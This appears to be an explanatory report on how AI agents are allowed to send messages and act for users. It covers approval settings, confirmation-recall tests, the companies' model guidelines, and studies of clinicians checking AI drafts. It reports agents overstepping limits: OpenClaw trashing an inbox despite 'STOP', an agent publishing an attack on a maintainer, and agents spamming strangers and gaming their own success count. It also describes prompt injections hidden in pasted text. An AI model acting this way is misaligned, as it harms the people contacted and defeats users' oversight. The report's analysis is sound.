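| Arrangement | Example | What the person still sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only access | Claude's Gmail connector with its sending functions turned off | The full draft, in their own mail app, before they send it | The draft goes out of date, or the person sends it without reading it |
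| Approval per message | ChatGPT's default for texts; Claude's default for email outside Auto mode | The proposed message and its recipients | The person misses an error that only the earlier conversation would reveal |
| Permission per conversation | "Always allow sending to this chat" in ChatGPT | Later messages to that chat, after they have gone | The agent brings in private information from another conversation |
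| Permission per tool | "Always allow" for a sending function in Mistral's product | Later messages from that tool, after they have gone | The agent writes to someone the person did not have in mind |
| No approval | Claude's Skip mode, or Auto mode when the check flags nothing | Messages already sent, if the person looks for them | A mistake or planted instruction takes effect before anyone can stop it |

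Auto mode's risk falls between the last two described, because its automated check can stop some messages that Skip mode would send. But if an email passes the check, the user finds out about it afterwards or not at all, just as in Skip mode.

Permission to send messages in one conversation is narrower than permission to use a whole messaging tool, but how much narrower depends on the conversation. Standing permission for a chat with one's partner lets the agent reach one person, while the same permission for a work group lets it reach all two hundred members. The latter may do more harm in practice than permission for an email tool that the user needs only for two suppliers. Both kinds of permission allow the agent to send a message that accepts a contract as freely as one that says "see you at six".

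Individual users can limit Claude to drafting messages by turning off its connectors' functions for sending, replying and forwarding. But this works only if the agent has no other way to send. As Thurrott notes, ChatGPT Work can already take control of a Mac or a Windows PC, and an agent with that ability might open Gmail in a browser and press Send. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work's own browser always asks for confirmation before consequential actions. That safeguard is useful, but it means users must again approve messages one at a time, which they meant to avoid by turning off the sending functions.

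### The argument over draft-only access

Draft-only access keeps an agent from sending a bad message even if nobody notices the problem in time. A planted instruction can't make the agent send anything, and a draft the user forgets to read stays unsent. Requiring approval for each message also makes the agent wait, but the option to stop being asked may be next to the option to approve. A user who picks it in a hurry gives up review of every later message that the permission covers.

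The user can also review a draft more easily in Gmail, where they can read it below the messages it answers, check the full list of recipients and change any sentence before sending. They can do this when they have time. An approval request tends to arrive while they are doing something else and an agent is waiting for the answer, which encourages a quick decision.

Responsibility is also clearer when the user sends each message. Recipients will hold the user to an email even if an agent wrote it, but a user who opens a draft and presses Send has at least made the statement their own. If an agent in Auto mode promises a customer delivery by Friday, the user may not find out until Thursday. Clicking Send on each message is little work compared with dealing with a promise like that.

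People who want agents to send messages themselves can reply that the delay in waiting for approval matters more than the effort of a click. Much everyday correspondence is coordination, which becomes less useful the longer it waits. A text saying that the user is running ten minutes late is useless once they have arrived. Finding a date for five people may take a dozen short messages, and if each waits in a drafts folder until the evening, an agent that could have settled the date by lunchtime takes several days.

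Waiting for review can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent drafts a reply at 9 a.m. offering a client Thursday afternoon. At noon the user gives that slot to someone else, and at 5 p.m. they find the draft, which reads well, and send it. The slot was free when the agent wrote the email, and if the agent had sent it immediately, the client could have taken the slot first.

The strongest argument for letting an agent send messages itself concerns the user's attention. A folder of forty drafts may include 38 routine confirmations and two messages that disclose something sensitive or promise money. A person who has to send all forty will probably skim the last of them, which may include the two that matter, so pressing Send doesn't prove that they read each message. If the agent sends the confirmations itself, the person can give the other two the time they need.

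Human assistants have long sent letters and emails in their employers' names, and few people consider that reckless. A good assistant knows which client is touchy and which subject to avoid, and usually asks when unsure. Employers also extend an assistant's freedom gradually, after seeing how they handle small matters, whereas a user who chooses "Always allow" can give an agent the same freedom after a single acceptable message.

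There is a convincing case for letting agents send messages that the recipient expects, that contain little beyond a time or place, and that a second message can correct. The case is weak for forwarded emails, first contact with a stranger, and anything that discloses private information or makes a promise. For these, draft-only access is worth the delay. Current permissions make it hard to separate the two groups because they sort messages by chat, tool or estimated risk, and the same client may receive a harmless confirmation and a risky promise on the same day.

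Users can approximate this by setting different permissions for each channel. Someone might let ChatGPT text one family chat without approval, keep approval on for every other conversation, and leave Claude's Gmail connector able to write drafts but not send them. They would still have to use the family chat only for family matters and occasionally check the messages the agent sends there.

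## Models trained to ask before they act

An approval setting in ChatGPT or Claude applies to a whole type of action. When an agent calls the function that sends a text, ordinary software always holds the text until the user responds, whatever the model's confidence level. But the software can't distinguish a lunch invitation from an offer to settle a lawsuit.

Developers can also train the model to stop and ask. The model then decides, from what it has read, whether the next step needs the user's approval. For example, it could send a lunch invitation without asking but hold a settlement offer for approval. If the user knows two people named Anna, it could also ask which one to write to, even without a rule for that case. The drawback is that if the model doesn't ask when it should, the message goes out without the user's review.

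Products combine this training with pauses enforced by software because software can enforce a pause only before actions it recognises. A connector's sending function is easy to recognise because it has a name. But an agent working in a browser clicks on points on the screen, and a click might open a menu or send an email, so the app relies heavily on the model to predict what the click will do. Payments are easier to distinguish from other actions, so the wallet for OpenAI's dots can require a fingerprint or similar check even if the model misjudges a purchase.

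### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025. It read websites from screenshots and used them with a cursor and keyboard, so a lot depended on the model recognising when a click would have significant consequences. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company rated tasks and actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising actions such as purchases and emails.

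In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator drafts the email and asks whether to send it, even though the user has already told it to. The question is still useful, because the user hasn't seen the wording yet.

On sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, Operator also had a watch mode, which paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The pause didn't depend on the model noticing a problem, but the user had to sit and watch, and people can keep a page open without reading it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, Operator gave the user control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and took no screenshots while they typed.

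OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as deciding on a job application. In a test on artificial examples, the model refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused.

OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected users to request, including purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. In those five cases, Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item from a restaurant.

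OpenAI tested the trained model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This figure, called recall, isn't lowered by needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. It also doesn't measure whether users notice the mistake when the model asks. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from errors by about 90%. To get that reduction when the model asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch nearly every mistake they are shown.

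Operator stopped often, but not always at the right moment. Futurism quotes an early user who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

When OpenAI repeated the confirmation test on a newer version of Operator, the rate rose to 94%, and the model asked before every financial transaction. In July 2025, the company combined Operator's browsing with research tools, a terminal and connectors in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% for the new agent, but calls this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. It lists the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly below the figures OpenAI had reported earlier, so a difference of one or two points between products means little.

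ChatGPT agent did better on the actions OpenAI considered critical. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending "high-stakes communications". The 99.9% figure is reassuring for a message like a resignation letter, but less so for an email sent to the wrong person, which may look routine.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a cloud browser for work on websites. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Work's own browser always asks, which is a stronger claim than a recall of 91%, but the 2025 percentages describe older models and can't show how reliably the current product asks.

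### What the companies tell their models about pausing

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and each uses its document in training. OpenAI added principles for agents to its document, the Model Spec, in September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's summaries of later updates, the most recent from August 2026, list no changes to those principles.

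OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope defines which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. A product setting can establish the scope, as when a user turns on automatic code edits, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent replies with a plan for flights and a hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Once the user agrees, the agent can make several bookings without asking again. It must ask before going beyond the plan, even if it judges the extra step would help the user.

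Within its scope, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and minimize side effects, which OpenAI says include sending emails. If a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants it to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any it picked by mistake. If a user has trouble with a colleague, the agent can suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

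Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell with substantial contributions from Joe Carlsmith, gives the model more discretion. Askell and Carlsmith argue that clear rules are predictable and harder to manipulate, but often fail in situations nobody anticipated. They generally prefer to cultivate judgement, and think firm rules make the most sense where mistakes would be very serious.

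Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user requests them. This standard for harm is narrower than OpenAI's concern with irreversible side effects. Sending an email is irreversible, but most emails harm nobody, so under the constitution Claude has less reason to hesitate over a routine one. Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is asked to do.

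Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a surgeon who has concerns about an operation and should decline it rather than stop halfway through. Claude should likewise raise its concerns before starting a task, because leaving it half-finished can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

Both companies discourage unnecessary questions, but for different reasons. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Askell and Carlsmith list excessive check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful, and they reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe. OpenAI's concern, approval fatigue, matters more for safety.

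### "Reply to everyone who is waiting on me"

Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction, and the agent finds twelve unanswered emails. A colleague wants a file that the user has already finished. A client wants a discount, two people want to meet on the same afternoon, and a supplier wants an explanation for an unpaid bill. Another email is a newsletter from a shop that is "waiting to hear from you".

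Under the Model Spec, sending replies is part of what the user asked for, unlike messaging a colleague uninvited. But the instruction doesn't specify who counts as waiting, what the agent may promise or which replies it may send without approval. The London example suggests covering all of this in one proposal, so that the user could make one decision instead of twelve. The agent would first read the emails, which commits the user to nothing, and then list whom it would answer and roughly what it would write. It might offer to send the routine replies and leave its replies to the client and the supplier as drafts.

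Claude's constitution leads to a similar result. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Answering the newsletter would be too literal, and granting the discount to end the client's wait would be too liberal. Claude could reasonably send the colleague the file at once, since asking first would waste the user's time. It should sort out the clashing meetings before it sends anything, because otherwise it might promise the afternoon to one person before noticing the clash, when the user would have chosen the other.

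Software can enforce parts of an agreed scope. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. An app could then block a thirteenth email or any reply after the deadline, even if the model no longer took the agreement into account. A limit such as "make no promises" would be much harder to enforce, because the app would have to interpret the meaning of each reply.

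Neither approach helps much with facts the agent can't see. The company's lawyer may have told the user by phone not to answer the supplier, but to the agent, the supplier's email looks like one somebody forgot to answer. The user can remove the supplier if the agent shows them the list, but may never get the chance if it sends whatever seems straightforward.

### How often Claude asks in practice

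Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real work. It analyses millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The data included 500,000 Claude Code sessions.

On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by Cosmic JS, a software company. A turn is the work that follows a user's message. Claude's questions also gave people a chance to redirect it, so counting only interruptions would understate how often they had one.

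It doesn't show that Claude asked at the right times. A question about which of two designs the user prefers would count as asking, though it may have nothing to do with preventing harm. Interruptions may also be rare because people aren't watching. To judge Claude's questions, someone would have to check whether it should have asked in the turns where it didn't, as OpenAI did in its much smaller tests.

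*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

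That explanation is plausible, but it may not account for the whole rise in automatic approval. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by the Greek Courier, 2026) that Claude Code requires manual approval by default. Some people may always have wanted fewer requests and only later changed the setting. People who reach 750 sessions were also probably happy with Claude from the start, so their habits may differ from newcomers' for reasons other than experience.

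Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, so anyone who does step in has more to check.

The Decoder reports that, in products built on the public API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is understandable, since checking every step of a compiler would take a long time, but it makes the model's own questions more important on complex tasks.

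The study offers limited guidance on messages. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example of such actions. Much of the activity was software development, whereas an agent that answers email all day would take irreversible actions far more often. Even if Claude readily asks a programmer about a design, that doesn't show it would ask an office worker before sending a reply.

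### When the model doesn't ask

The best reason to train models to ask is that they can react to the content of a task. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user pastes in an article about productivity and wants a summary to email to their team. The article ends with a hidden instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether the user really meant the last part. An app that requires approval for forwarding would also stop the theft, but its request might show only an address and some attachments, while the model can explain what is wrong.

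But a model that usually asks will sometimes fail to, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of risky actions. If misses were independent, a model with 92% recall would have a 57% chance of failing to ask at least once in ten risky actions. With 99.9% recall, the chance would be only 1% in ten actions but 63% in a thousand, and a busy mailbox could produce a thousand messages in a few months.

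A model's errors and its failures to ask about them aren't independent, because the same misunderstanding can cause both. For example, an agent that has confidently picked the wrong Anna has no reason to ask which one the user meant. Operator's training partly avoided this problem by having the model ask before sending an email, however confident it was, which gave the user a chance to notice a wrong address. A model that asks only when it is uncertain will interrupt less often, but it won't ask about its confident mistakes.

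Prompt injection can also override the model's judgement. In 31 test scenarios built from attacks that had worked on earlier versions, Operator was susceptible in 62% of cases without OpenAI's mitigations and 23% with them. An attacker who can get an agent to forward an email may also be able to get it to act as if the user had already approved. A pause enforced by the app would still happen in that case.

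Writing a principle down also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic found that training on ordinary conversations had been enough to align models used mainly for chat, but not agents that use tools. Most of its alignment data for Claude 4 was chats without tool use. A model might therefore explain well why it should check before sending an email, but still send one without checking.

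A typed instruction, such as "ask me before you send anything", is even weaker. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations. An agent can lose the instruction when this happens, as one did while working through its user's inbox.

It therefore makes sense for the app to enforce a pause before actions that it can recognise and the user can't undo, and to let the model ask further questions. Some products use an automated reviewer for part of this checking, which means fewer requests for the user but adds another model that can misjudge an action. For the twelve replies, a rule requiring approval for messages to anyone outside the company would hold back the email to the supplier even if the agent thought it harmless. The agent could still send the colleague the file, and ask first if it noticed that the only copy was marked "draft".

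## Incidents in which review was missing or failed

Over the winter of 2025–26, agents cleared out a researcher's inbox, sent thank-you notes to strangers and published an attack on a volunteer programmer. No software held these actions until a person had seen them. The people running the agents had relied on a typed instruction or on the agents' judgement.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

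In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, OpenClaw, was an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions she sent from a phone. It could run shell commands, including ones that searched her mail and moved it to the trash, and only her instruction required it to wait.

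The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. This is done because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Yue wrote that her instruction disappeared during compaction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a description of her screenshot on his blog. One of the agent's commands carries the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Her post about it got nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

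Many headlines said that the agent had deleted Yue's inbox, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent telling her it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived mail stays in the account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. The agent also told her that it remembered her rule and had violated it, which seems to contradict her explanation. But she had just repeated the rule in her question, so the answer doesn't show what was in the model's context while it was clearing the inbox.

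Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident. Her trial on a small inbox was sensible, but it couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when a conversation exceeds the model's limit.

Afterwards the agent saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. This rule is still a written instruction, though it is stored outside the conversation. The developers made a more reliable change in version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both without effect. The phrases work only if the user is watching and sends one as the whole message. An approval request enforced by the app, like those in ChatGPT and Claude, would have paused the first deletion for approval even after the model lost the original instruction.

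Another OpenClaw user, software engineer Chris Boyd, gave it access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Daily Star.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, is a public experiment in which agents with their own computers, email accounts and a group chat pursue a shared goal. On 22 December 2025, its co-creator Adam Binksmith asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to the instructions in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

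The agents could email anyone through Gmail, and nobody reviewed their emails before they went out. The agents had their own checking procedure, "Law M", but it only confirmed that an email had been sent, not whether anyone would want it. After clicking Send, an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that the number of emails in the Sent folder had gone up.

On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the incident from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It then worked in several short sessions, entering the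 address in one, the subject in the next and six paragraphs of thanks in a third. Three times it recorded that the email had not yet been sent. After the third, a person could have read the draft, but the agent started another session and sent it. The whole process took about six minutes.

AI Digest's summary, which Claude wrote and which may contain errors, puts the total at 157 acts by that evening. It mentions one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business. The agents had been counting the emails they sent, a number they could increase on their own, instead of the appreciation they had been told to seek.

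In November, the project had already reported that its Claude agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities, other non-governmental organisations and game journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which kept many of the emails from reaching people.

On 26 December, the team told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Later that day it also ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub, which the agents had begun preparing instead. Binksmith acknowledged that the team should probably have changed the prompt during the earlier campaign. Willison at first thought it would be better to disable the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for a new account. The prompt is therefore necessary, but the same kind of control failed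 Yue two months later. Requiring approval before the existing accounts could send email would at least have closed the easiest route.

The agents then built a website where people could ask for help, and asked Binksmith to approve it. They checked Gmail for his answer all afternoon, but none came. An approval step needs someone available to respond, and AI Village had been set up to run almost without people.

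### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article attacking him.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes a statement in which the operator says they asked the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to blog frequently so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages, which meant the operator would see a post only when everyone else could. When the agent mentioned a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

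The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own GitHub account and website. This protected the operator's private data but not the people the agent wrote about.

Matplotlib did have human review. In his first post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that any new code needs a person who can show that they understand it. The project had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than the change itself would have taken him, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. He closed the agent's submission as a matter of routine.

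The agent described its reaction in a log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, while the agent's own test showed 36%. It wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it without needing anyone's approval, and linked to it under the code the maintainers had rejected. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact and speculated that he felt threatened. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

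Whether the agent acted alone is uncertain. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials on either side of it suggest that the operator left out a "not". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. GitHub records compiled by Shambaugh show that the account was active almost continuously for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. A person is therefore unlikely to have typed everything, but the operator could still have given a single instruction.

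The agent's personality file included the instructions "have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training.

After the criticism began, the operator told the agent "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology but left the attack post online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and its activity on GitHub stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. An approval request before publication would have given the operator a chance to stop the post, but someone who tells an agent not to ask might well have chosen "Always allow".

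### What the recipients knew and objected to

Pike knew that a machine had written to him. The email came from an address beginning "claude-opus-4.5" and was signed with the model's name. It ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system, and warned that conversations with the system were public by default. Pike was still furious. In a post, he objected to companies spending trillions on wasteful equipment and then having their machines thank him for "striving for simpler software".

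Other recipients objected to being contacted at all. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." A reviewer who only corrected the wording would not have prevented these complaints. Willison argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and he considers the lack of human review a more serious problem than the agents' mistakes.

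Willison also saw people blame Anthropic for the email, although the company had no part in running the experiment. The email named AI Village, but readers can easily mistake a model's name in the signature for the sender's. A notice that AI wrote a message should also identify the person or organisation responsible for it.

It helped Shambaugh to know that he was dealing with an AI, because he understood that the 1,100-word attack didn't come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. But he couldn't find out who was responsible, and he has called for rules that identify agents, trace them to their operators and make those operators liable. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally from people who had followed a link straight to its blog.

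He contrasts this with the case of Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the incident using quotations AI had made up and attributed to him. Nobody at the site had checked them against his post. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Readers knew who was responsible for the false quotations, but they couldn't know who was responsible for the agent.

Recipients differ in how strongly they react to emails from agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email that says in its first line that an AI agent wrote it. The agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and was not allowed to use its operator's identity. Schneier found the email "vaguely coherent" and remarked that plenty of humans write to him in the same way. The blogger behind AI Weirdness was less patient with an agent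 that sent six emails within a minute, though any one of them might have passed as an ordinary enquiry if it had arrived alone.

A polite, accurate message can also be addressed wrongly. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to email three lawyers for quotes, and it addresses one email to all three. Each lawyer can then see who the competitors are and reply to the whole group. An approval request would show three correct addresses and a well-written email, so the user would have to notice that the lawyers should be emailed separately.

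### A study of 290 reports of file misuse

These incidents became known because the people involved were prominent or wrote about them in detail. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected a broader set of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, public pages where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

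Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage.

Missing or failed user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the action had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. In one, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file, and the approval request shows a dense shell script. One of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which gives permanent permission for a command that can rewrite other files as well. A short command can be just as hard to assess, because approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains.

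Missing or failed review was seldom the only cause. The model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and the software that carries out its commands contributed in 218. In 28 cases, the model had lost an instruction when the software compacted a long session, as happened in Yue's case. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so a user who relied on its closing summary would often not have learned of the problem.

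The collection can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Users have little reason to report a dangerous command that they spotted in an approval request and refused, and they can't report damage they never notice. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product or where they tend to complain.

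Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, but this figure has the same limitation. In Anthropic's study, experienced Claude Code users chose full automatic approval for an even larger share of their sessions. Without comparable usage figures for all the products and users in the collection, readers can't tell from the 28% whether automatic approval makes damage more likely.

Zhong and colleagues propose changing when people review an agent's work. Their experimental system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and shows the user which files it has altered before any of the changes become final. This gives the agent something close to draft-only access to files. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS also prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive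 file.

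## Doctors reviewing replies drafted by AI

An agent sent the thank-you email to Rob Pike without anyone reading it first. Hospitals provide much more evidence about what happens when a person reads an AI-drafted message before it is sent. Since 2023, health records systems have given doctors and nurses drafted replies to patients' messages, and researchers have studied how clinicians use and check these drafts. The drafts come from a tool built into the records system, not from an agent that can send messages.

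Patients write through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical records. Portal messages increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025, to an average of 5.4 a year per patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

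Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the workflow in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. When a clinician opens a patient's message, a drafted answer appears with it. The clinician chooses "Start with Draft" to edit that text or "Start Blank Reply" to write their own. This is a form of draft-only access. In all seven live trials they reviewed, the records software came from the American company Epic, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts.

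### Four errors in eighteen drafts

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published an experiment on whether physicians catch mistakes in such drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained an error, including one with a typo in the name of a medicine, one with outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

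The fourth draft answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The child needed urgent care, but the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Such advice looks normal to someone who already believes the child has a stomach bug. Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

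At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. That means at least four physicians per error edited the draft but left the mistake in, so an edit is weak evidence that somebody checked the message.

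In a survey after the task, 19 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted them, 16 said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a reply containing an error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention fell because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and how hard it is to think of another diagnosis once the draft has given a plausible one. Overwork may have contributed too. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

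The study also can't show how many physicians would have missed the child's condition when writing from scratch, because every message came with a draft. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because they knew no real patient would read the replies. But people often take more care when they know researchers are studying their work, so the physicians may instead have been more careful than usual.

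### What unused drafts cost

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examines what clinicians do with drafts in ordinary work. Soumik Mandal and colleagues analysed the records system's logs of more than 55,000 patient messages for 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City between October 2023 and August 2024.

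When the system showed a draft, the professionals started their reply from it 19.4% of the time. The share rose from 12% to 20% during the study as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model. Physicians preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, healthcare professionals took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds they took when writing from scratch. This may overstate the benefit, because the professionals chose when to use a draft and may have done so mainly for easy questions, which they would have answered faster anyway.

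The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Mandal and colleagues couldn't tell whether people read the drafts they didn't use, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes their estimate that reading a draft adds 135.42% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone.

A rough calculation with these figures shows that reading unused drafts can cancel the time saved by using others. Of 100 incoming messages, about 20 get a reply. The 19.4% presumably refers to those, since staff only choose whether to start from a draft when they write a reply. They would then use about four drafts and save a little over a minute and a half in total. If a patient's message takes 20 seconds to read, its draft takes another 27 seconds. Reading four of the 96 unused drafts would cancel the saving, and reading all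 of them would take about 43 minutes.

Clinicians probably skip or skim many AI drafts. But they have to look at a draft to learn that it is useless, and if they stop looking, they also miss the good ones. Mandal and colleagues suggest producing drafts only for messages where they are likely to help, which would remove many of the useless drafts without requiring clinicians to read faster.

### Estimating the editing

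Clinicians may still have to rewrite most of an AI draft. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing such drafts would need. The Dartmouth team gathered 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system, each with a patient's message and the clinician's reply.

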